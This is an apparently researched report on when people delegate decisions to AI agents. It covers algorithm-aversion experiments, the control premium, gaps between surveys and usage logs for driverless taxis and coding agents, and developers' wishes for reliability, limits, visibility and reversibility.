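Checking can also do harm, because people sometimes refuse requests they should have allowed. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused between 8% and 14% of harmless requests. If the lamp seller wrongly refuses 8% of good refunds, and each refusal costs her $2 in emails and ill will, each check costs her about $0.16 more, and even the careful version saves her only $0.12.

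In experiments, people often depart from this kind of calculation and keep decisions that a machine would make better. Most of these experiments involve forecasts or quiz answers with a few dollars at stake, and people choose between keeping the whole decision and giving it up. The experiments are therefore better evidence about why people keep control than about how often they would check an agent.

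### Losing faith after a mistake

The best-known finding comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and forecast how well real students had done. Before making ten forecasts, each person chose whether to be paid for their own or for those of a statistical model that used the same information. Each forecast that came close would earn them $1. Some had already seen the results of 15 practice forecasts by the model, some had seen the results of 15 of their own, some had seen both, and some neither.

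The model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen its forecasts tested against their own, although the model had done better in the practice round in 83% of these cases across the five studies.

This effect was moderate in the first study (a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model) and small in the other three that tested it (0.12 to 0.23). In one of those three, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

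People seem to hold mistakes against a machine more than against a person. In all four studies that tested this, people lost confidence in a model after seeing its errors. Seeing a human make larger errors clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In a study that asked people to rank American states by number of airline passengers, those with no practice expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six. But they also expected a person to get about 17 right, and the average person got two, so someone who learned both results should still have bet on the model.

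In terms of the formula, these people overestimated p for the machine compared with p for themselves. That doesn't explain everything, because most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, apparently because they preferred human judgment.

In Claude Code's records, experienced users approve fewer actions individually than less experienced users do. The results above might lead one to expect experienced users to give the agent less authority, because coding agents often make mistakes in front of their users. One possible reason for the difference is that people who lost faith in the agent stopped using it before becoming experienced users. Another is that a developer can correct an agent's mistake and carry on, while people in the 2015 experiments had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none.

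### When people can change the answer a little

The same three researchers tested the effect of allowing corrections in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People again chose between their own forecasts and a model's, but some could adjust the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. The researchers told everyone how far off the model was on average.

| Task and sample | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could |
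|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 76% if they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles; 73% if they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts |
| States' airline passengers, 1,040 people online | 47% | 75% if they could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks; 77% if they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts |
| Students' test scores, 816 people online | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% if they could move each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles |

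These effects are large, and they hardly depended on how much people could change the forecasts. The model for test scores was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so adjusting a bad forecast by two percentiles could do little to fix it. Yet permission to make that small change raised acceptance by about 20 percentage points, which a wish to prevent errors doesn't explain well.

People didn't use all the control they had. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3. In a fourth study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more tolerant of the model's errors and more willing to use it again.

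People who could adjust the model's forecasts were usually more accurate overall, because many more of them relied on the model. But in the airline study, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount did no better than people who couldn't change any. They made larger changes than people with a five-rank limit, and those changes made their results worse. A narrow limit on each change preserved most of the model's accuracy, and about as many people chose to use the model.

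*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* offers the explanation that people want to have had some part in producing a result. If so, the lamp seller might accept an agent's refunds more readily if she could change each one by a dollar, even if she rarely did. A permission prompt may not satisfy that wish, because it lets her stop a refund but not change it. The forecasting studies are better evidence for letting people edit an agent's work than for asking them to approve it.

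### Paying to decide

People who value deciding for its own sake should be willing to give up some money to do it, an amount economists call the control premium. It is hard to measure because someone who insists on deciding may do so because she thinks she will choose better, so an experiment has to separate a preference for control from overconfidence.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a quiz in *The Control Premium*. According to a 2012 version of the paper, each participant previewed questions for 15 seconds, then estimated her chance of answering her own correctly and an anonymous partner's chance of answering his. She then chose repeatedly whether to bet $20 on one of her answers or one of his. The screen showed only the two probabilities she had given.

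Suppose someone can bet on herself or her partner to win $20, and she gives herself a 60% chance of success and her partner 65%. A bet on herself is worth $12 on average, and a bet on her partner is worth $13. If she still bets on herself, she gives up an average of $1 to keep control of the outcome. Overconfidence can't explain her choice, because her estimates already include it.

Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of choices, although by their own estimates they would have earned the most by doing so in 56.4%. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of her expected earnings from these bets to do this. The true amount may be higher, because the display made it obvious when a choice would lose money. A separate group, who saw the questions but never estimated any probabilities, bet on themselves more often, although overconfidence could also have affected their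 choices.

People vary widely around the average. In the 2012 version, the most common premium was zero, though more than a quarter of participants had a positive premium. Some preferred to leave the outcome to their partner. A company that relied on the average might give every customer extra control that many of them don't value.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) found that most participants preferred to have control. Each pair had a "principal," who started with the right to make a decision, and an "agent," in this case another person. Whoever made the decision chose one of two projects and how much effort to put in. More effort made success more likely but cost the decider more.

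Each principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to delegate the decision. At that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been equally attractive to her. Each option was equivalent to a gamble with known odds and payouts. The researchers later showed her both gambles without mentioning the earlier game and measured how much she valued each.

On average, principals required the gamble from delegating to be worth 16.7% more to them than the gamble from keeping control before they would let someone else decide. If keeping control was worth $10 to a principal, delegating had to be worth about $11.67 for her to treat the two as equal.

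The premium grew with the amount at stake, so it still mattered in more serious decisions. It was also larger when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's, which is surprising because a principal has less to fear from an agent who wants the same things. If the same is true of AI agents, making an agent share its user's goals wouldn't by itself remove the user's wish to make the decisions.

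The formula can include this by adding v, the value a person places on having the decision:

p × L × d + v > c

When the lamp seller catches only 13.6% of mistakes, checking a $50 refund loses her about ten cents. If she values having the final say at more than that, she is right to keep checking, provided she knows how little checking protects her. Owens and colleagues similarly argue that losing money through overconfidence plainly leaves people worse off, but that it's less clear they are worse off when they knowingly pay for control.

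The percentages from these experiments don't apply directly to agents. A shop owner who paid 8% of each $50 refund to approve it herself would spend $4 per refund, or $1,200 a month for 300 refunds, and few owners would pay that much. Someone who enjoys making a single decision about her own earnings may still be glad to stop approving hundreds of refunds. The participants were also deciding whether to hand control to another person, and people often treat advice from machines differently.

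### When people prefer the machine

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often trust a machine more than a person. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, then guessed again after receiving advice. The advice was 163 pounds for everyone, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people.

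The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then changed to 152 would have moved 9 of the 20 pounds, or 45%. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from people. The results were similar when people predicted the popularity of songs (37% and 21%) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (38% and 26%). The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average those researchers expected people to trust the algorithm less.

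This is consistent with the 2015 experiments. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and people in the 2015 experiments who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split. People seem fairly willing to trust a machine at first but quickly lose confidence when they see it make mistakes.

People's willingness to hand over a decision also depends on whom the machine replaces. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 403 people chose whose estimate would decide their pay in the airline task. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. People's confidence in themselves therefore explains part of what looks like distrust of machines.

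That 66% is well above the 47% who chose an unchangeable model for a similar airline task in the 2018 paper. People in the 2018 study knew that the model missed by 4.3 ranks on average, and they were choosing for 20 forecasts instead of one. Either difference might explain the gap, but plausibly, stating a model's average error makes some people avoid it, even when their own average error is larger.

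People can trust an algorithm more than a stranger and still trust it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates. An average of that many estimates is so much better than one person's guess that these participants should have adopted the advice almost completely, but they moved only about a third of the way toward it.

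When 70 American national security professionals made forecasts, they gave less weight to advice than ordinary participants did, whether the advice came from people or an algorithm. With algorithmic advice available, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. Skilled workers may therefore be slow to hand over tasks that an agent does better.

### Do people want predictable results?

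*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. When outcomes were hard to predict, participants often preferred riskier, more erratic methods, such as human judgment, to steadier ones, even though the riskier methods often performed worse.

The researchers argue that this happens because people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, but much less about the difference between a bad forecast and a terrible one. They call this diminishing sensitivity to error. As a result, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people will accept more very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones.

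Suppose one method is always off by 10, and another is exactly right half the time and off by 24 the other half. The steady method has the lower average error, 10 compared with 12. But if someone's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the steady method causes a displeasure of about 3.2 every time, while the erratic one averages about 2.4 (half of 4.9). This person would choose the erratic method.

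Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, found the same tendency in 16 more studies. In one, 250 people saw how many spotted petals 35 flowers had and predicted the number on the next flower. The flowers averaged 3.2 spotted petals, but the most common number was five, and 68% of people predicted five or close to it. They were trying to be exactly right, at the risk of being far off. In two studies that tested people's skill with numbers, more skilled people were more likely to do this, so confusion is an unlikely explanation.

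The same tendency may lead people to reject a machine they know is better. Chicago Booth describes a study in which people learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. They then kept forecasting for themselves, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. They compared the algorithm with their goal when they should have compared it with their own forecasts.

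But a wish for perfection doesn't fully explain why people reject a model. In the 2015 experiments, many people rejected the model after seeing it make mistakes, even though they thought it was more likely than a human to be exactly right.

These results are evidence against the claim that people want predictability, if predictability means consistent quality. They don't show that people would accept an agent that ignores its limits. A bad forecast in these studies cost a participant at most a small bonus, whereas an agent's bad action can empty an account. The lamp seller might well prefer an agent that writes brilliant replies to customers half the time and clumsy ones the other half over one that always writes dull replies. But she would be unlikely to accept an agent that handles refunds perfectly for a month and then sends $5,000 to a stranger. When customers ask for predictability,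 they may mostly be asking for limits on what the agent can do to them, a preference that Dietvorst and Bharti's studies didn't test.

### Which conditions favor human control?

People have good reason to keep control when a mistake is hard to undo. If the lamp seller can recover a wrong refund with $5 worth of effort, L is $5 and even a careful check saves her less than five cents. If she can't recover the money, L is the full $50. The consumers in PYMNTS's survey who wanted more oversight of decisions they couldn't reverse followed this logic, though a survey can't measure how carefully they would have checked.

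Personal accountability also raises L, because the person in charge may suffer more than the direct loss. In the 2015 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues cite evidence that people judge professionals more harshly for taking advice from an algorithm than from a person. A doctor who follows a computer's bad advice may therefore be blamed more than one who follows a colleague's. So it can make sense for the doctor to keep the decision even if patients would do better with the computer. Accountability might also explain why the national security professionals ignored advice, but confidence in their own expertise explains it at least as well.

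The evidence on subjective tasks is more mixed. Wheeler and colleagues review earlier research which found that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective, and resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them. But participants in Logg and colleagues' research readily took an algorithm's advice about songs and romance.

The difference is probably that those participants were predicting other people's tastes. A prediction about next week's song chart turns out right or wrong, and an algorithm may well make it better than a person would. But a woman choosing her own coat decides what counts as a good choice. An agent can easily misjudge that, and she will notice immediately, so p and d are both high and it makes sense for her to stay involved.

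When people enjoy a task, the time an agent saves them is worth less. If the lamp seller likes writing to her customers, an agent that does it for her takes away something she values, even if it writes better emails. This fits the surveys in which people who feared losing fulfillment wanted less automation. Wheeler and colleagues also cite research in which people who published AI-written text felt less ownership of it, and young professionals said that ChatGPT reduced their sense of accomplishment by removing the challenge.

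People are most likely to keep control when they shouldn't after they have seen an agent make an error. A clumsy email that a customer complains about may reduce a user's trust in an agent more than a bookkeeping mistake that loses ten times as much money but goes unnoticed for a year. Seeing an error does provide useful information about p, but people tend not to compare a machine's errors with the ones they would have made themselves.

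### Do the older results hold for newer AI?

The experiments from the 2010s used simple statistical models or human partners, and handing a decision to either is very different from handing it to an agent that can book a flight. Newer research supports some of the older findings better than others.

*In Praise of Computation* (2025) offered people a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings, and they were about equally divided. That doesn't support the idea of a general aversion to algorithms. Many people moved toward the algorithm after learning something about it, though many others didn't. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) cites recent research in which people became more willing to delegate as AI improved. A company that treats reluctance as a fixed trait will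 probably misjudge many of its customers.

The finding that people want some part in the result has held up better. Wheeler and colleagues describe an experiment in which 248 people used an agent built on a language model for everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. Users' trust and their joint performance with the agent depended on the quality of the agent's plan and on how involved users were in carrying it out. Involvement is therefore relevant to real delegation as well as to forecasting, though the experiment doesn't show that a token amount would be enough.

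Having the power to intervene might be enough for some people. Participants in Yan's experiment who set "ask" rules wanted that power much more than they used it, like the forecasters who left much of their permitted adjustment unused. However, the participants may have had other reasons for approving the assistant's requests.

Nargund and colleagues' own experiment gives some idea of which part of a task people want to keep. They had 21 chess players team up with a chess program against an opponent. On each turn, the player chose either the type of piece to move or the specific move, and left the other choice to the program. Many players felt that choosing the piece gave them more control, even though the program then decided where it went. Their choices also depended on how good they thought the program was and how hard each part of the turn seemed.

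Claude Code users divide planning and execution with the agent in a similar way. The chess program wasn't a language model, and 21 members of one chess club are a small and unusual group. But together the two findings suggest that people can hand over much of the work and still feel in charge, as long as they set its direction.

Sharing control can also make results worse, as it did in the airline study. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Nargund and colleagues, found that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. If the agent is better than the user at a task, her contributions may make the result worse. She may still prefer to be involved, but a company shouldn't tell her that her involvement makes the agent more accurate unless it has checked.

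## Why do stated wishes and actual use come apart?

In surveys, many people say an agent should always check with them first, yet many people who use agents switch the checks off. There are at least six explanations for this, and some don't require anyone to have changed their mind or misdescribed themselves.

| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The survey question describes something different from what the product offers | Show survey respondents the product's own settings and ask them to choose |
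| People who use a product differ from the general public | Put the survey question to the product's users |
| Experience changes what people want | Give the product to people picked at random, and ask them before and after |
| A survey answer costs nothing | Tell a random half of respondents that they will have to live with their answer |
| Defaults and effort decide for people | Start new users on different settings at random, and see who switches |
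| People can't put their wishes into words | Check whether their words or their past choices better predict what they choose next |

Hardly any of the evidence about AI agents comes from tests like these. Driverless taxis are a useful comparison because pollsters asked Americans about them long before most people could ride in one.

### Wishes that only look contradictory

The lamp seller might tell a pollster that she wants to stay in control of her refunds, then in the same week cap refunds at $50 and turn off the approval prompts. She has contradicted herself if "control" means approving each refund, but if she meant that no refund should be big enough to hurt her, the cap gives her what she asked for. A cap without prompts can satisfy both a wish for few interruptions and a wish for firm limits.

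Opinions about AI in medicine fit together in a similar way. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults. Respondents were generally open to AI handling both administrative and medical tasks, but largely didn't want it to work without human oversight. When Pew asked how comfortable they were with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. Many of these people might be happy with a hospital where AI drafts a diagnosis and a doctor reviews it, even though critics could cite the 60% figure against it.

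People can also trust a machine and still want a way to overrule it. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, describes a survey of 8,567 American adults from February and March 2026. Three in four wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something went wrong. People who had ridden in one were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transportation to be more reliable, but wanted manual control just as much.

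A person contradicts themselves only when no arrangement could satisfy all their answers about the same action, for example if they insist on approving every refund and also on never being interrupted. Yan's participants came fairly close when they approved kinds of actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, though some may have changed their minds after seeing a specific request. Most comparisons of surveys with usage logs are much weaker evidence of contradiction because they don't follow the same people.

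Two surveys can seem to disagree because they count different answers as a yes. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports another Pew survey from February 2026 in which only 7% of Americans said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one. Batur and Pendyala found that about 25% would be comfortable riding alone, but they included people who were "somewhat comfortable." Pew's total rises to 23% if it includes the 16% who gave that answer. If the choice of which answers to count can more than triple a result between two surveys taken at about the same time, it could also account for much of the difference between a survey and a usage log.

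### Users are not the public

Suppose 260 of 1,000 adults would consider using an agent, the same share as in Conjointly's Australian survey. If all 260 start using one and 104 of them let it run without asking, the company's usage log will show that 40% of users do so. A survey of all 1,000 adults will find about 10%. Both figures are right, and they differ even though nobody has said one thing and done another, because the survey also counts the 740 adults who don't use an agent.

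The 40% is only illustrative. It is close to the share of sessions that experienced Claude Code users ran without approvals, which is little evidence of how Australian shoppers behave. But the example shows how large a gap can arise just from whom a company counts.

The share in the log can also move in the opposite direction from the number of people who use auto-approve. Suppose another 240 people join and only 24 of them use auto-approve. The share falls from 40% (104 of 260 users) to about 26% (128 of 500). A manager might conclude that customers were losing interest in autonomy, even though 24 more people had chosen it.

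Losing customers can have the reverse effect. If 100 of the 156 original users who kept approvals on left, the share running the product without approvals would rise from 40% to 65% without anyone changing a setting.

A company can find out how much of a gap comes from selection by asking its users the same question pollsters asked the public. If 40% of users say they would let an agent run unasked, selection explains the whole gap in the example. If only 10% say so, there must be another cause. The FCA's survey allows a rough version of this comparison. People who had used AI were more willing than respondents overall to let a financial service act alone, so selection seems to matter, but most AI users still said no.

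### What driverless taxis can tell us about experience

Bishop reports that 71% of Americans would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. In YouGov's November 2026 study *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

Meanwhile, Waymo's driverless taxis completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 357,000 rides a week, and 50% more than in September 2025.

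These figures don't contradict the polls, because Waymo can grow quickly even if most people don't use it. California has roughly 30 million adults, so even if every ride in a week had carried a different adult, only slightly more than 1% of them would have ridden that week.

A better test is whether people change their minds after a ride. The market research firm JD Power (2024) found that riders rated their experience 8.53 out of 10 on average. Both it and the two surveys from 2026 found a large difference in confidence between riders and everyone else.

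| Source | Answer | People who had ridden | People who hadn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone in one | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power, October 2024 | Confident riding in a fully automated car | 76% | 20% |

People who have ridden in a self-driving car chose to do so and aren't typical Americans, so their views don't show that a ride turns skeptics into supporters. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in one, compared with 3.1% of people with some college or an associate degree. The figure was 12.8% among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those 65 and older.

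Their percentages also show that selection could, in principle, explain the whole difference. Out of 1,000 adults, about 70 had ridden in a self-driving car, and roughly 50 of those were comfortable riding alone. Among the other 930, roughly 195 were comfortable. About four-fifths of the comfortable people had therefore never ridden in one, so it is quite possible that most of the comfortable riders felt that way before their first ride.

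Some evidence does point to learning. JD Power found that 34% of people who lived in cities with driverless taxis but hadn't ridden in one were confident in them, compared with 20% of non-riders generally. Selection into riding can't explain this gap. If anything, it should have lowered the 34%, because the keenest residents had probably already ridden and so weren't counted. InsideEVs, a news site about electric cars, reports a similar pattern among parents in a 2026 survey. About 30% of those in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a driverless taxi, compared with 12% in cities without Waymo.

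Perhaps people find the cars less alarming once they see them every day. But the companies chose where to launch, and residents of those cities may already have been more open to new technology. Surveying the same residents before and after a launch would help distinguish these explanations, as would giving free rides to people picked at random.

National opinion of driverless cars has hardly improved. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that 19% of Americans told Gallup in 2018 that they would own or lease a driverless car, and 19% said the same in October 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected such cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, while the share who thought they were the safest option fell from 18% to 13%. The lack of growth in demand is only weak evidence against learning from experience. Just 10% of Gallup's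 respondents had ridden in a driverless car, so even if a ride made people 30 percentage points more likely to want one, the national figure would have risen by only three points. The question was also about owning or leasing, and people who don't want a driverless car of their own may still be willing to hail one.

People can even become more willing to use a service while liking the company less. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026, but more of them would consider using it. Someone might resent the empty cars on her street but still call one when she needs a ride.

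Riding in driverless taxis probably makes people somewhat more comfortable with them, but these surveys can't show by how much. The same uncertainty applies to coding agents, where auto-approve is more common among experienced users.

People probably also learn less about agents from using them than they learn about taxis from riding in them. A passenger knows within half an hour whether she arrived safely. If the lamp seller's agent refunds the wrong customers, she might not notice until she does her accounts, and in the meantime she would trust the agent more because she hadn't seen its mistakes. A taxi ride also ends when the passenger gets out, whereas an agent may keep access to its user's email for months.

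### Answers without consequences and settings nobody chose

Surveys may overstate how much people want an agent to ask first, because respondents don't have to answer its prompts, and a lost bank balance is easier to imagine than a few hundred small interruptions. Hypothetical questions could also overstate how willing people are to let an agent act without asking, because someone who tells a pollster that an agent may spend $200 of her money hasn't put $200 at risk.

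Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) asked 1,542 American adults how likely they would be to try a service like Waymo if it were available to them, and 56% said not very likely or not at all likely. That leaves up to 44% who might try it, far more than the 5% to 10% who say in other surveys that they have ridden in a driverless car. Some of the 44% may have exaggerated, but many live in places without driverless taxis, so the difference doesn't measure how much people exaggerate.

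A company could measure this directly by asking users how often its agent should seek permission, after telling a random half of them that they will use the agent with their chosen setting for a week. If 50% of the people answering hypothetically wanted to approve every action, but only 35% of the others did, the lack of consequences would account for the 15-point difference.

Usage records have a similar weakness, because users may not have chosen their settings. Suppose a company randomly assigns new users to two groups of 1,000. The first group starts with approval prompts on, and 200 people turn them off. The second starts with prompts off, and 300 people turn them on. The share working without prompts is then 20% in the first group and 70% in the second, even though people in both groups want the same things on average.

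The experiment shows that about 20% of people dislike the prompts enough to turn them off, and about 30% want them enough to turn them on. The remaining half keep whichever default they are given. Some of them don't care, some never found the setting, and some would care if they knew what it did. If the company had tried only one default, it would have counted this half as supporters of it.

A temporary default or obstacle can have the same effect. Waymo averaged around 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August 2026, about 9% below June, and then ridership jumped by roughly 24% in September. Hubbard points out that the dip coincided with a period when Waymo had stopped using freeways and was only gradually returning to them, which would have made the service less useful for longer trips. Californians probably hadn't lost interest in driverless taxis for those two months. Low use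 of shopping agents is similarly hard to interpret because few merchants sold through them.

### When people can't say what they want

People may also describe their wishes badly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy her a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she didn't want but hadn't thought to rule out.

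Ellis and Huang, economists at Monash University, tested whether an AI could learn more from people's choices or from their instructions. They recruited American adults online, excluded those who wrote useless instructions or pasted text into them, and analyzed results from the remaining 267. Each participant went through four steps.

1. She chose between two lotteries 13 times. In one such choice, she could take a sure prize or an 80% chance of a larger one.
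2. She wrote an instruction telling an AI how to make similar choices for her. She could look back at her earlier choices while writing.
3. She decided whether an AI acting for her should receive her choices or her instruction.
4. She made 13 new choices herself, without knowing that the researchers would compare them with the AI's predictions.

Participants' bonus came from one lottery that they or an AI had chosen, so they had a reason to take every step seriously. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.5 predict each person's 13 new choices from different information.

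| What the AI knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| Her written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The AI did as well with two informative choices as with the written instruction. These were either two hard choices, in which the lotteries were close in value, or two choices designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. The AI learned little from easy choices, in which one lottery was plainly better, because almost everyone answered them the same way.

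The main problem seems to have been putting the preferences into writing. An instruction that Claude wrote from someone's choices worked about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were also longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the ones people wrote. But when Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its instructions were no more useful than those people had written.

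Choices had the greatest advantage over instructions for people with less orderly preferences. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances by four, which shouldn't change the person's preference under standard theory. Among participants who never departed from the theory in this or a similar way, instructions worked about as well as choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that the others had more complicated preferences, which are harder to explain in a few sentences.

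Choices led to better predictions for 46% of participants, instructions did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, 56% of participants picked the AI that predicted them better, which isn't significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. Most people picked the AI they believed would do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from misjudging which was better.

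This experiment separates the difficulty of expressing a wish from several other explanations. The same people gave both kinds of information, so selection can't explain the result. Both also affected their pay, so the result doesn't come from comparing real choices with answers that had no consequences.

Still, the three-point gap between choices and instructions is less than half a decision out of 13. Participants were choosing between gambles with stated odds, not deciding whether an agent could send email or spend money without asking. Instructions for a real agent might be easier to write, because "never pay more than $50" is simpler to put into words than an attitude to risk. They might also be harder, because people can forget to mention complications that a lottery doesn't have, such as angry customers or lost parcels.

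The test also favored choices, because Ellis and Huang judged each prediction by whether it matched a later choice. If someone chose carelessly in both rounds, an AI that copied her carelessness would score well. They acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her statements and choices differ for other reasons. She might write what she thinks sounds respectable, or choose what is most pleasant now and regret it later.

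An agent given both a user's choices and her instruction may follow either one. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and GPT 49%. A user who switched between the two models could therefore get different decisions without changing anything she said or did.

### Are surveys just talk, and are clicks the truth?

People's words help predict what they do, so it is a mistake to dismiss surveys and count only behavior, as some people may. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, a short written instruction raised the AI's accuracy from 65% to 71%, two-thirds of the improvement it got from seeing all 13 choices.

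Surveys can also reveal wishes that logs can't record. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't take the wheel, so Waymo's records don't show whether anyone wanted to. Yet people who had ridden in self-driving cars wanted manual control as much as people who hadn't. Some of them ride without it, so they evidently want it but don't consider it essential. Similarly, if an agent offers only "approve everything" and "approve nothing", its logs can't show that many users would prefer a spending limit.

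Others treat clicks as people's true preferences. One problem is that, in the example with two defaults, half of the users would seem to want whatever the company had picked. Predicting clicks well doesn't solve this, because an AI could predict a tired developer's next approval almost perfectly and still fail to identify which actions she would want to stop.

Survey respondents are cautious about agent autonomy, while Claude Code users make heavy use of auto-approve. Differences in the people and tasks probably explain most of this gap. They would produce a large gap even if everyone described their wishes accurately and acted on them. Experience may widen it, but measuring by how much would require following the same users over time.

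## What would make users accept more autonomy, and when should an agent stop to ask?

Developers mostly say they would give an agent more autonomy if it were more reliable. In more than half of their answers, they also ask for limits on what it can do, a clearer view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its mistakes. They most want it to stop before it changes something critical and when their instructions are unclear. But developers differ so much that any single default will be wrong for many of them.

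### What developers want in return

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, researchers at two American universities surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. About half used agents every day, and four in five used Claude Code.

The survey received 583 submissions, mostly through social media posts and referrals, and the researchers kept 203. They removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated or otherwise invalid, including five from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. They then removed 251 that took less than 13 minutes, since the survey should have taken 20 to 30 minutes, and another seven after checking suspicious answers by hand. This strict screening probably excluded some honest people who answer quickly. But the main results were in the same direction among the 79 participants recruited through Prolific, none of whom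 finished too fast.

The researchers asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into categories. An answer could fall into more than one category.

| What developers wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliability, such as getting the work right and checking it | 66% |
| Visibility, such as showing what the agent does and why | 35% |
| Limits, such as permissions and protection for sensitive data | 34% |
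| Reversibility, such as backups and an easy way to undo changes | 19% |

Fifty-nine percent of the answers mentioned visibility, limits or reversibility. One developer would happily give an agent broad freedom if it were hard for the agent to cause "a large, silent failure."

These wishes fit the earlier formula, in which a check is worthwhile if p × L × d is greater than c. A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes, which lowers p. Limits and an undo button lower L, the loss from each mistake. Visibility instead lets the user catch a mistake afterward. If the lamp seller can read a list of the day's refunds and cancel any of them before midnight, she has less need to approve each one.

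Developers could ask for these features without giving anything up, and nobody tested whether they would grant more autonomy after getting them. Their answers also depended on the question. Of the 90 people who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. About 60% mentioned reliability in each case. Part of the difference in how often they mentioned limits may be that the second question allowed only one improvement.

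Reliability might be enough for some people, since 41% of the answers mentioned none of the other three. But the researchers point out that people get less practice at catching failures when a system fails less often, a problem first noted in the 1980s. A user who hasn't seen a wrong refund in six months may not notice the next one, so being able to undo it matters more.

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners about particular permissions, and their answers also depended largely on how much damage an agent could do. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to let an agent read things without changing them, 81% were more willing when its access had clear limits, and 57% were more willing when they trusted the tool or its maker. But 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 67% were less willing to approve a request that didn't fit the task.

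Many also had limits they said they would never relax. About 62% would never give an agent sensitive data, 59% their email or other personal information, and 56% full administrator rights. These people were thinking about software work, where an agent rarely needs to read their email. If they feel the same way about consumer agents like Muse and Dots, that could be a problem, because those agents are much less useful without access to email.

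### Developers differ more than their activities do

It seems sensible to give an agent more autonomy for some kinds of work than for others, and developers do this a little. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 53% of developers chose 4 or 5 for testing on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work), compared with 34% for planning. But 12% closely supervised testing, and 13% let the agent plan independently.

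The researchers estimated that differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between the 11 activities accounted for 2.1%. The other 70.3% includes random error and individual habits, such as one developer trusting an agent with tests but not documentation while a colleague does the opposite.

Suppose a company sets one level of autonomy for everybody and measures its error as the average squared gap between that level and what each developer chose. Setting the best level for each activity instead would reduce the error by about 2%, setting it for each developer by about 28%, and doing both by about 30%. A personal setting therefore helps much more than a setting for each activity, but would still leave most of the error.

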